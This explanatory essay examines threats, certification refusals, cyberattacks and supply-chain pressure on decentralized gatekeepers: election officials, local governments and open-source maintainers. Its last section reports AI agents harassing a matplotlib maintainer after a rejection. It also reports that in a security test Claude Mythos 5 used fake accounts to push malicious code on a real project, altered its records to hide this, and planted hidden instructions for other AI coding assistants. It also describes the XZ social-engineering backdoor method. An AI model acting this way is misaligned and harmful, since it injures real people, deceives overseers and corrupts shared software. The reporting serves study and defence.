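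If the charges are right, one person with envelopes and flour could frighten officials in all 50 states without AI. Officials evacuated election offices in Louisiana and Oklahoma, while the Postal Service intercepted many other letters before they arrived. The letters shared stock warnings of coming arrests for treason instead of being personalized, and the shared wording helped investigators connect them. Investigators also had fingerprints from one letter and video of the suspect's car at mailboxes in three cities. Emailed threats in 700 different wordings would offer none of these clues, but they wouldn't force evacuations as envelopes of powder do.

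### Boards that refused to certify

After an election, a local board usually certifies the results by signing a statement that the totals are complete and correct. The state then combines the local totals and certifies the outcome. Since 2020, some board members have refused to sign.

In November 2020 the two Republicans on the four-member board of Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, voted against certifying the county's election results, then reversed themselves within hours. In June 2022 the three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify, and two of them complied. The third still voted no, saying he was relying on gut feeling and not on evidence. That November the two Republicans on the three-member board of Cochise County, Arizona, let the legal deadline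 for certifying pass. A judge ordered the board to certify that day, and it did. Leaving out the county's votes could have flipped two close races from Republicans to Democrats. One of the two Republican board members later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

These officials refused without needing to be threatened, because they or their supporters believed false stories about stolen elections. The same stories had reached board members all over the country. This is a common-cause failure in which the shared cause is a belief. The belief spread through television, social media and rallies, at no great expense per official, well before AI could write a tailored argument for each one.

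By 2026 refusals to certify had become almost routine in some places. After the midterms, Republican members of canvass boards, the local bodies that check the results, declined to sign in six Colorado counties (Robinson 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). State law requires only a majority of the board to certify. In El Paso County, for example, the board consists of the county clerk and a representative of each major party, so the other two members could certify without the Republican representative. The state certified the election on November 27. Had Colorado required every signature, six people could have held up the results of counties with nearly half of the state's population.

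When one board member refuses to certify an election, the majority can certify it anyway, as in Colorado. In Cochise County, two of the three members refused, so somebody outside the board had to intervene. States have numerous safeguards for such cases, according to the Brennan Center's *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2024). Courts enforced the law whenever counties refused to certify in 2022, as America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026) notes.

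David Brown, a Republican who refused to sign in Boulder County, had a more serious objection than most. He complained that the board was asked to vouch for an election it couldn't examine, though he didn't allege any wrongdoing. The state considered matters such as software security and the chain of custody of ballots outside the board's authority. He is right that a signature given under those rules proves little about fraud. But a board that could investigate anything before signing could also delay a result indefinitely. Colorado leaves finding errors to the courts and to an audit that compares a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. The canvass board therefore has little power to catch a false result or block a true one.

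### The records requests of 2022

In the summer of 2022, activists flooded election offices with requests for "cast vote records", the files that show how a machine read each ballot. Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer who promoted false claims about the 2020 election, had urged his followers to ask for them. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so offices would soon be free to discard those from 2020. Near-identical requests reached offices in almost two dozen states while their staff were preparing for the midterms.

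Copying a template made it easy for thousands of people to take part, but it also made their requests somewhat easier to answer. A clerk who has worked out an answer, or borrowed one from the next county, can send it to everybody who used the same wording. The greater burden was the timing, along with having to log each request and check whether it asked for something else. The election went ahead on schedule.

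Software could remove that relief by wording every request differently and asking for different records each time. The clerk would have to read each request in full, and an answer from the next county would help little. In 2022 the flood required thousands of people who cared enough to send a letter. Now one person could produce it, possibly under thousands of names. The Bipartisan Policy Center lists a greater risk of frivolous records requests among the burdens that some state laws have recently added to the job.

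### Threats of prosecution in 2026

The most serious pressure on election officials in 2026 came from the national government. Early in the year, the FBI seized hundreds of boxes of ballots and other materials from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. In the last weeks before the midterms, the Justice Department warned officials across California that it could prosecute them for processing ballots that it said came from likely noncitizens, up to 20,000 in all (Henderson, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides With Trump DOJ on Election Officials Order*). The department also pressed officials in Washington State to hold back the ballots of 405 voters, though it conceded in writing that some of them might have become citizens. Federal agents also went to election offices to press officials to set ballots aside (Nissenbaum, 2026, *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials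 have stoked fear*).

Officials had expected something like this. In the Brennan Center's survey that winter, 45% were concerned about politically motivated investigations of election officials, about twice the 23% concerned about an assault at home or at work. More than a dozen state and local officials were hiring outside lawyers to prepare for federal demands for voting records, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials prepare for chaos as Donald Trump aims to swing midterms*.

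Unions and civil rights groups sued over the threats. On October 30 a federal judge, Trina Thompson, ordered the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to stop threatening officials for lawfully counting the disputed ballots. Late the night before the election, a three-judge appeals panel voted two to one to suspend her order. Within hours a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case, which put the order back into force as the polls opened. Later on Election Day, a panel of 11 judges voted six to five to suspend it again.

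The administration was then free to repeat its threats, but it had lost the fight over the ballots. The day before the election, the Supreme Court refused to make California set the ballots aside, and no justice publicly dissented. Another judge barred the two departments from demanding that California officials separate the ballots, finding that the departments had probably violated the part of the Constitution that leaves elections mainly to the states. A third judge temporarily stopped the departments from sending states lists of suspected noncitizens.

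Thompson wrote that the departments had made their lists with help from AI, and that election workers feared prosecution over them. This may be the closest thing to a documented use of AI against election officials in the 2026 campaign, but the software picked out voters and didn't tailor the threats to the officials who received them. California officials considered the list unreliable. An automated list with many errors can still be a burden, because officials must choose, for each name, between ignoring a lawful voter's rights and ignoring a prosecutor.

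### How the midterms went

Voting on November 3 ran smoothly. KSL's *Election day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues* reported that the worst problems were flooded polling places in Florida and the Southwest and faulty ballot scanners in New York, which delayed counting but didn't stop people from voting. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* that equipment trouble in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering. Those claims could discredit local officials even if no one attacks their offices.

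Certification does not seem to have broken down after the threats. Lawson (2026) reported in *Iowa Certifies Most Midterm Results After 1.38 Million Ballots Cast* that Iowa's governor's race was still uncertified on November 25. That was probably routine, since Iowa's constitution leaves the official count for governor to the legislature, which meets in January.

There also seems to be no public report of an AI-made personalized attack on an election office during the campaign. The voice-cloning scams that the FBI warned about in October targeted voters and donors. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. That operation targeted editors and readers rather than election officials. The lack of reports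 is only weak evidence that no attacks took place. In 2025 election officials told the Brennan Center that nearly two in five threats never reached the police, and an office may not discover for months that someone has stolen a password.

The smooth election is also a weaker test of the system than it appears. Voting Rights Lab, which campaigns for voting access, says in *Lessons From the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that wide margins relieved pressure on flaws that a closer election could have exposed. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, so an attacker who wanted to deny them a majority would have had to overturn at least 42 races. In *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, Huseman (2026) asked whether the courts, the officials' preparations or the size of the Republican defeat had prevented a confrontation. One election can't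 separate these explanations, but the size of the defeat can't explain the rulings on California's ballots, which came before anyone knew the margins.

### Threats from strangers and threats from governments

Most strangers who threaten a clerk will never act, and obeying one wouldn't stop the others, so their threats are more likely to wear officials down until they leave. The Justice Department can prosecute an official and drop the case if the official complies, which makes its threats much better suited to capture. An investigation also punishes officials who have done nothing wrong, because lawyers cost money whether or not charges follow. A large county can absorb that cost more easily than a town with a part-time clerk.

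Local independence gives election officials little protection against threats from strangers. It may even make matters worse, because a clerk with no superior may have nobody to call for help. But it did help officials resist the national government. If the president could have given orders to county clerks, he wouldn't have needed to threaten them, and he could have replaced anyone who refused. Because he couldn't, officials were able to say that state law required them to count the ballots. Party loyalty doesn't fully explain their resistance, since America 2.0 lists Republican election officials in Utah, Idaho and Georgia among those who resisted federal pressure.

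But independence also protected the boards in Otero and Cochise counties, which were wrong, until a higher authority overruled them. A state with the power to correct counties can also bully honest ones. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that some states have introduced criminal and civil penalties for unintentional errors by election officials, and independence from Washington does not protect officials from those penalties.

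The disputes in Cochise County and California ended well partly because judges made the final decision, rather than the local officials or the government above them. The judges settled both disputes before the delay could change a result. They could act quickly because election law spells out most of what a local official must do. If a clerk had wide discretion, it would have been harder for a court to correct or defend them.

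## What do cyberattacks on local governments show about many small defenders?

The closest precedent for a personalized attack on many low-level officials is a Russian operation against the people who ran Florida's elections in 2016. Since then, criminals have locked the computers of cities, counties, a state government and the companies that serve them. These attacks show how far the damage spreads after attackers breach one office, which is useful evidence whether or not they used AI.

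### The emails to Florida's election offices

In August 2016, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, installed malware on the network of a company whose software many American counties used to manage their voter rolls. In November, they sent phishing emails to more than 120 accounts belonging to Florida county election officials. Both findings come from special counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference, as quoted by CBS News. Earlier reporting had identified the company as VR Systems of Tallahassee, which had clients in at least eight states, according to StateScoop.

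Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mueller Findings Raise Election Hacking Fears in States* (2019) reports that the emails posed as messages from an election equipment vendor. Tailoring the attack this way took little effort, because the GRU didn't have to research 120 people. A clerk has good reason to open a message from the company that supplies the county's equipment, and if many counties use the same company, the same false message can be sent to all of them.

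The FBI believed that the emails got the GRU into the network of at least one Florida county government, though Mueller's office "did not independently verify that belief", the Miami Herald reported. Getting into one county would be a low success rate, but it would be enough for an attacker who needs only one opening.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) gives the fullest public account of what the Russians reached. The committee found that they had entered election systems in two states, but that none of those systems was involved in counting votes. It saw no evidence that anyone had changed a vote, though it warned that its view was limited.

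One of the two states was Illinois. The committee withheld the name of the other, calling it State 2, and described its elections as highly decentralized, with each county buying, configuring and running its own systems. In October 2016 the computer administrator of one county there told the FBI about a possible intrusion involving a server used for poll worker classes. Yet in December 2017 the state's top election officials told the committee that there was "never an attack on our systems", and that they would have personally known about one. By May 2018 the FBI suspected that intruders had got into two more counties. As of June 2018, none of the three counties had accepted the Department of Homeland Security's offer of help, nor had a fourth that the Russians had scanned for weaknesses.

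Decentralization probably limited the damage in State 2, since an intruder in one county's network would have had to start again in the next. But it also hid the damage from the people supposed to be in charge.

An official who opened the attachment was captured in a narrow sense, but there is no sign that this changed any official decision. The real aim may have been to discredit elections, since American intelligence agencies judged that Russia was probably trying to undermine confidence in them. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator at the time, told the committee that secretly changing a national result would be "incredibly difficult" and that damaging confidence was much more achievable. This made it awkward for officials to warn the public about the hackers in 2016, because a warning could itself persuade voters that the system was insecure.

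The Russians' choice of targets also fits the idea that attackers aim more widely when each attack takes less work. Scanning a website for weaknesses took almost no effort in 2016, and they seem to have scanned everywhere. Homeland Security staff found no political pattern in the states where they noticed scanning, and concluded that all 50 had probably been targets. Tailored email took more work, and the known messages went to only about 120 recipients.

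### Break-ins at statewide voter databases

The Illinois intruders broke into the state's voter registration database on June 23, 2016, by entering database commands into its website. Staff didn't notice until July 12, almost three weeks later, when traffic jumped. Staff took the site and database offline the next day and had both fully working again on July 28. The attackers kept trying the state's internet addresses five times a second until mid-August.

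The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the intruders viewed up to 200,000 voter records, including birth dates and parts of Social Security numbers. Brookings gives 76,000 as the number of voters whose data they stole, but the committee considered the amount stolen unknown. The database held records on 14 million registered voters, more than the population of Illinois, so it presumably included old entries. The intruders could have changed or deleted records, but the committee knew of no evidence that they had.

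A single vulnerability in Illinois's central website put every county's voter records within reach, whereas an intruder in one Florida county would have started with only that county's systems. The main effect in Illinois was a 15-day halt in registration, which the state itself imposed as a precaution.

Detecting the intruders in Illinois did help other states. In August the FBI sent out the internet addresses the attackers had used there, and 20 more states found connections from at least one of them in their own records. But the committee concluded that the warnings often went to the wrong people and gave them no clear reason to take this alert more seriously than any other. In one state, computer staff received a notice and never passed it on to the rest of the government.

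Another case shows how a county can expose a central system. In April 2016 a county employee in a state the committee called State 4 opened an infected attachment, which let a thief steal login details and post them online. In June someone used them to get into the statewide voter database, according to a federal intelligence center. The center said the intruder could have altered that county's records but not the whole state's. State officials disputed part of this, saying the intruder would have needed more passwords to reach the database. Homeland Security and the FBI eventually attributed the break-in to criminals, with no definite link to Russia.

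This incident is close to the weakest-link story, in which one clerk opens the wrong file. Even in the more alarming account, limits on what one county's login could do kept the mistake from becoming a statewide breach. But the state still shut down its registration system for about eight days, so one county employee's click interrupted a service that every county used.

### A city, a county and a state

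Most attackers of local governments want money. They usually use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files, then demand payment to unlock them. As more organizations keep good backups, criminals have started to steal data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it.

On July 25, 2025, security software in St. Paul, Minnesota, detected someone misusing powerful accounts on a backup server. Staff disabled the accounts and hired a response firm the next day, but the intruders still had access. On July 28 they tried to encrypt the city's servers, and the city shut down its entire network. Emergency calls and payroll continued, while departments did other work by hand. National Guard specialists helped for 17 days, and more than 3,000 employees reported to an auditorium to reset their passwords, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025).

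St. Paul had clean backups from the day it detected the attack, and it refused to pay the ransom. The criminals then published about 43 gigabytes of files from a parks department drive. The stolen files held personal information on 12,484 people, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026). The city had restored only 75% of its systems by October 22, almost three months after the attack, though it described its recovery to legislators as swift, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025).

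In August 2025, Nevada's state government discovered a ransomware attack that had begun as early as May, when a state employee downloaded malicious software by mistake. The state put workers on paid leave, residents couldn't get driver's licenses, and employers couldn't run background checks on new hires. Nevada refused to pay the ransom and took nearly a month to fully restore its services, Newsday reported.

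Both attacks caused paralysis, but Nevada's reached services for a population ten times as large, as one would expect from a central system. Nevada apparently finished its repairs in a third of the time St. Paul took to complete three quarters of its own. The two governments may have counted restored systems differently, and two cases can't show whether central systems generally recover faster. But they show that the number of people affected is an incomplete measure of damage, because a small government that is down for three months may do its residents more harm than a large one that is down for one month.

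Winona County, in southeastern Minnesota, paid a ransom of $128,539 after a cyberattack in January 2026, according to *Winona County paid $128K ransom after cyberattack; then was attacked again* (Castle Work, 2026). Maureen Holte, the county administrator, said that the county's cybersecurity team had advised on the decision, and that the county paid to restore services and protect residents' personal information. Insurance covered about $50,000, and local taxes covered the rest.

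The first attack on Winona County was a case of capture as well as paralysis, though the attackers took only money and didn't try to control how the county governed. Paying them bought very little safety, because they could promise only that they themselves wouldn't attack again. On April 7 a second attack disrupted the county's systems for at least a week, and the authorities believe that different criminals were responsible.

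Responding to the January attack cost $196,740 on top of the ransom, and the April attack cost close to $300,000, according to MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026). St. Paul had $2.5 million in unplanned costs, according to the television station KSTP, as cited in Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026). Older attacks cost Atlanta at least $2.6 million and Baltimore more than $18.2 million, according to Built In's *Lessons From a Major Cyber Attack on a City Government*. Dividing these costs by each place's 2020 census population gives a rough comparison.

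| Attack | Residents | Cost of response | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winona County, January 2026 (without ransom) | 50,000 | $0.2 million | $4 |
| Winona County, April 2026 | 50,000 | $0.3 million | $6 |
| St. Paul, 2025 | 312,000 | $2.5 million | $8 |
| Atlanta, 2018 | 499,000 | at least $2.6 million | $5 |
| Baltimore, 2019 | 586,000 | more than $18.2 million | $31 |
| Nevada state government, 2025 | 3.1 million | at least $1.5 million | $0.50 |

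The local attacks cost at least eight times as much per resident as the one on Nevada. Part of the gap may come from differences in what each government counted, and none of these figures seems to include the time that residents lost. But some costs don't shrink with the size of the victim. A county of 50,000 people needs much the same experts as a state to find out how an intruder got in. Attacking many small governments separately can therefore cause larger total repair bills than attacking a single large government.

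Small governments also can't pay these bills alone. Minnesota agreed to cover 75% of Winona County's response costs, though not the ransom, and gave St. Paul $1.2 million. The National Guard helped both. Each government had its own network, but both depended on the same state for help, and the state might struggle to send experts to fifty counties in the same week.

### When the supplier falls

On the morning of August 16, 2019, ransomware struck local governments in Texas. The state's technology department soon counted 23 victims, most of them small, and attributed all the attacks to a single attacker (Bekker, 2019). No state agencies were hit.

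Gary Heinrich, the mayor of Keene, one of the cities, said the attackers had broken into the company that ran the town's computers. According to ITPro's *Hacked Texas government agencies face $2.5 million ransom*, he said many of the other victims used the same company because Texas towns often have too few staff to do the work themselves. Such companies manage their customers' machines remotely, with software that can install programs on all of them. The Next Web (2019) reported that the attackers breached that software and used it to deliver the ransomware.

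These governments had their own leaders and budgets, and none could give orders to another, but the attacker treated them as one target. The attacker demanded $2.5 million for all of them together, or about $109,000 each, which is not far from what Winona County later paid. A ransom of that size might not justify a separate break-in at every town, but the attacker gained access to all of them by breaking into one supplier.

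The ransomware paralyzed the towns only briefly. Critical services were running again after about a week, more than half of the victims were back to normal by September 9, and state officials knew of no ransom payments, according to Smart Cities Dive (2019). The state had a response plan ready and used it immediately. It probably helped that the towns had the same problem, since a method for removing the ransomware from one town could work in the next.

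Leaving the supplier wouldn't necessarily have made Keene safer, because a town with no computer staff of its own could be easier to break into.

In November 2025 a common-cause failure hit CodeRED, a Crisis24 service that sent emergency alerts for local governments and police across the country. The criminal group INC Ransom said it had entered the system on November 1 and encrypted its files on November 10, after ransom talks failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reported that local governments in 15 states had to notify their residents. CyberScoop reported that dozens of agencies went without the service for about two weeks and that Crisis24 permanently shut down the old platform.

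Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) describes the effect on one customer, a county in northern Minnesota that had used CodeRED for 12 years. The intruders did not reach the county's own computers, because staff used CodeRED through a website. But the county could no longer send alerts by phone call. It also lost direct access to the federal system that sends warnings to mobile phones, because the federal government had disconnected all CodeRED users. The county could still ask the state to send such a warning, which would take longer, or put out a message through broadcasters, its website or Facebook.

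The federal disconnection was sensible, since an intruder with CodeRED's access might have sent false warnings to the public. It also made the outage worse for every customer at once, including large ones. The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) reports that the Texas city lost the service too. A city that large can hire its own security staff, but they can't protect another organization's computers.

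CodeRED's failure was mostly paralysis, with some risk of discredit. Beltrami County had to tell residents to hang up on any CodeRED alert sent in the county's name. Residents who follow that advice may hesitate over the next genuine alert, especially if it comes from an unfamiliar replacement system. Crisis24 rebuilt its lists from a backup dated March 31, 2025, so people who signed up in the seven months before the attack could be missing without knowing it.

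Election offices have similar dependencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that more than half of American voters used equipment from a single company, ES&S, whose products were in 41 states. In the mid-2000s, ES&S had installed remote access software on equipment in about 300 jurisdictions. The company said it had stopped by 2007 and that the software was on computers for managing elections, not on the voting machines. The committee presented this as a weakness rather than an attack, but an intruder who found a way to exploit the software could have targeted about 300 independent offices in the same way.

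An organization chart shows who can give orders to whom, so it doesn't show dependencies like these. To find them, somebody would have to ask each office who can log in to its computers remotely, who stores its data, and which outside services it can't work without. The Florida emails are a reason to also ask whose messages the staff open without checking.

### How often small governments are hit

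Minnesota has required local governments and schools to report cyber incidents since December 2024, which gives it an unusually detailed count. In the first full year, the state received 269 reports through its online form from bodies outside its executive branch, according to Minnesota IT Services' *Minnesota's 2025 Cybersecurity Incident Report* (2026). Schools sent 81, counties 69, and cities and townships 53. In total, 58% of cases involved a compromised account or password, which phishing emails are often meant to obtain.

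Minnesota has 87 counties and about 2,600 cities and townships, so the reports come to 79 for every 100 counties but only two for every 100 cities and townships. Counties are probably more attractive targets, since they hold more data and run more services, and some townships have almost no computers. But the smallest governments may also be less likely to notice or report an intrusion. Minnesota IT Services thinks a meaningful number of incidents go unreported, for reasons that include short staffing, fear of embarrassment and ignorance of the law.

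Its figures on monitoring suggest how large the gap could be. The state offers local governments and schools a service that watches their computers around the clock for signs of attack. Of the about 3,300 bodies eligible for the state's help, 215 used the service, and 40 of those (19%) reported an incident during the year. Those 40 made up 26% of all the bodies that reported, which implies that roughly 114 others did. Even if all 114 were eligible bodies that didn't use the service, they would be less than 4% of the roughly 3,100 in that group.

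Monitored offices were about five times as likely to report an incident. Monitoring is unlikely to attract attackers, so either it reveals incidents that other offices miss, or the offices that sign up were larger and had more problems to begin with. Both may be true, since several joined after an attack. Either way, a lack of reports from a small town is poor evidence that it's safe, just as a lack of attacks on Italian politicians can mean that criminals already have what they want.

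This also makes it hard to compare centralized and decentralized administration by counting known attacks. A state government can't hide the loss of its licensing system, but a township clerk may never find out that an intruder controls their email account. A fair comparison would have to check a random sample of offices of every size for intrusions, including offices that had reported none.

Even the governments that were attacked differed widely in capacity. Before it was attacked in July 2025, St. Paul had a chief information security officer, software that monitored its devices, and backups disconnected from its network. Keene had to hire outsiders to run all its computers. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that decentralization "can be a strength" for election security, but added that each office has to know the limits of its own defenses and how to get help quickly.

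## What happens when AI agents pressure volunteer gatekeepers?

Small governments depend on software suppliers, and those suppliers depend on open-source code that volunteers look after. Anyone may read, copy and change this code, and companies build a great deal of it into their products. Each project has one or more maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version. An outsider can propose a change by sending a pull request, which a maintainer can accept or close.

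Open-source software is a decentralized institution because it consists of many thousands of projects, none of which can give orders to another. Its maintainers resemble low-level officials, and many are unpaid. But a county clerk's mistake mostly affects one county, while a maintainer's mistake can reach everyone who installs the next version. People download matplotlib, a tool for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, about 130 million times a month.

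Projects also build on each other, so a program may contain hundreds of smaller packages by different people, and bad code in any of them can compromise the whole program. An attacker can therefore look for the package with the most tired or trusting maintainer. Reaching a target by tampering with software it relies on is called a supply-chain attack.

### How fake accounts wore down the maintainer of XZ Utils

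The best-known attempt of this kind, which came to light in 2024, targeted XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. It apparently didn't involve AI. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained XZ alone for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. The following spring, accounts in the names of Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Over the next year he gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, including the right to publish new versions.

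In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor that would have let whoever held the key run commands on many Linux servers. The script that activated it was in the package people downloaded but not in the project's public code, so reading that code probably wouldn't have exposed the backdoor.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, discovered the backdoor five weeks later, when he was testing the speed of a database and noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long. By then the bad version had reached mainly test releases of Linux, and Linux distributors quickly withdrew it. The accounts that had pressed Collin had almost no other presence online, and most people who have studied the case think they were fake and used to help Jia Tan. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind any of them.

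Jia Tan won Collin over without bribing or threatening him. Complaints from the fake accounts made Collin feel that he was failing his users, and Jia Tan offered the help he needed. The attack took more than two years of work on one person, but software may now be able to write both the helpful changes and the complaints.

### The refused code at matplotlib

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks by itself, proposed a change meant to make matplotlib run faster. The agent was called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal and describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

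Shambaugh regarded the decision as routine. Matplotlib requires every submission to involve a human who can show that they understand the code, and the project had set this task aside for beginners. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up for a newcomer than he would have needed to make the change.

In response, the agent went through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of being prejudiced, insecure and protective of his "little fiefdom". The post mixed real details of his work with invented ones. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable". It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

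The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and otherwise sent it replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

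OpenClaw agents can edit the file that describes their personality. The operator shared what was supposedly this agent's file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to "be an asshole". The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards.

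He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a directed attack because the operator could have sent the agent one instruction at any point. Early on, Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* was more skeptical, describing some human intervention as likely.

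Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether someone told the agent to attack, since harassment becomes easy either way. That is true for a single victim, but the distinction matters for predicting how many victims there will be. If agents attack only when told to, the number of attacks depends on how many people want to hurt a maintainer. If a careless setup is enough, it depends on how many people leave agents running unsupervised, and there may be far more of them.

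### Why the pressure on Shambaugh failed

The post failed as an attempt at capture. Shambaugh didn't reopen the request, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including anyway.

Shambaugh calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He had recognized the attack's author as an AI agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had also experimented with similar software, removed his personal information from the companies that sell it, and had several free hours that day to write a reply. Few county clerks have these advantages, and Shambaugh expects that the next thousand targets won't be ready.

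The project also helped him, because it had a written rule he could point to and other maintainers he could discuss the code with. Collin had neither when the complaints about XZ arrived. The agent also had little to offer in return for obedience, because it had already published its accusations, and accepting the code would not have made people forget them.

The attack was more successful at discrediting him. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog and readers hadn't seen the original discussion. This is only his impression, but it suggests that a refusal can look bad to strangers even when the reasons for it are public. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and apologized.

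Publicity may also affect maintainers who were never attacked. A maintainer who has read about what happened to Shambaugh might accept a mediocre change from a pushy account to avoid the same treatment, and that decision would go unreported.

### The security test that reached a real project

Five months later, an AI agent tried something much closer to the XZ attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data as an exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. They hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended.

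The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the model. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that the agent also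 told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

People outside the test became suspicious before those running it knew anything was wrong. The agents' unauthorized activity began on July 25, but the institute's security team didn't notice unusual network traffic until July 28. The team shut everything down within an hour, but the agent had already tried to hide what it had done in response to the public challenge.

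Mythos 5 used the same method as the XZ attackers, with one identity submitting code and others pressing for its approval. Its haste probably made it easier to catch, since new accounts vouching for a stranger's code are an obvious warning sign. In the XZ attack, Jia Tan spent years doing useful work before adding anything harmful. Software can easily be that patient, and an automated system could keep up hundreds of helpful false identities for two years, compared with the few a person can manage.

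One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents working on the same exercise found and used them. A failed attack can therefore help the next attacker. The same agent had also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. If many maintainers check submissions with the same assistant, one hidden instruction could compromise all their checks, which would be a common-cause failure.

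### What newer models did

The institute later recreated the situation in simulations, where the agents could not reach real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in more than half the runs. Newer Claude models rarely or never did so.

That improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models also more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, so they may have become safer or just better at recognizing a test. Not every newer model improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in about a third of the runs, more often than the company's earlier models, although it usually stated that its tool results were fake.

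In a separate experiment based on the original incident, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise did little to stop Mythos 5 from attacking. When the researchers asked the model directly, it often answered that an attack would harm someone. Maintainers therefore can't count on an agent to stop when it has good reason to know that its target is a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its stated reasons were mostly practical barriers, such as trouble setting up an email or GitHub account, and less often the harm the attack would do. Practical barriers therefore seem to have been more reliable than refusals based on harm, but a more capable model may get past them.

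These results come from hacking exercises with the usual filters turned off, so they don't show how often a model sold to the public would behave this way. Developers' filters offer less protection against an agent like MJ Rathbun, because its operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### Too many submissions to review

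AI-written code can paralyze a volunteer project even though most of it isn't an attack. Matplotlib's maintainers adopted their rule about human involvement because a surge of poor submissions was using up their review time. At first people pasted in text from AI tools, but by early 2026 agents were submitting changes by themselves. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a "tidal wave" of such code and notes that similar material had turned up in the Linux kernel's documentation.

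Agents can generate changes much faster than volunteers can review them. Suppose a project has three volunteers who each spend four hours a week on reviews, at twenty minutes per submission. They can review 36 submissions a week. Ten agents that each produce one an hour around the clock would submit 1,680, enough to fill the reviewing time of 46 such projects. Better code would not solve this, because maintainers have to read good submissions as well as bad ones, and may have to read the good ones more carefully.

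Some projects have gone further than matplotlib. At the end of January 2026, the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving many worthless ones written by AI. The same month, the company behind tldraw, a drawing tool with public code, began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders.

Such restrictions save time now but may leave projects with fewer defenders later. People usually become maintainers by first contributing small changes, which is why matplotlib reserves easy tasks for beginners. Ending rewards may also discourage honest researchers from reporting real flaws.

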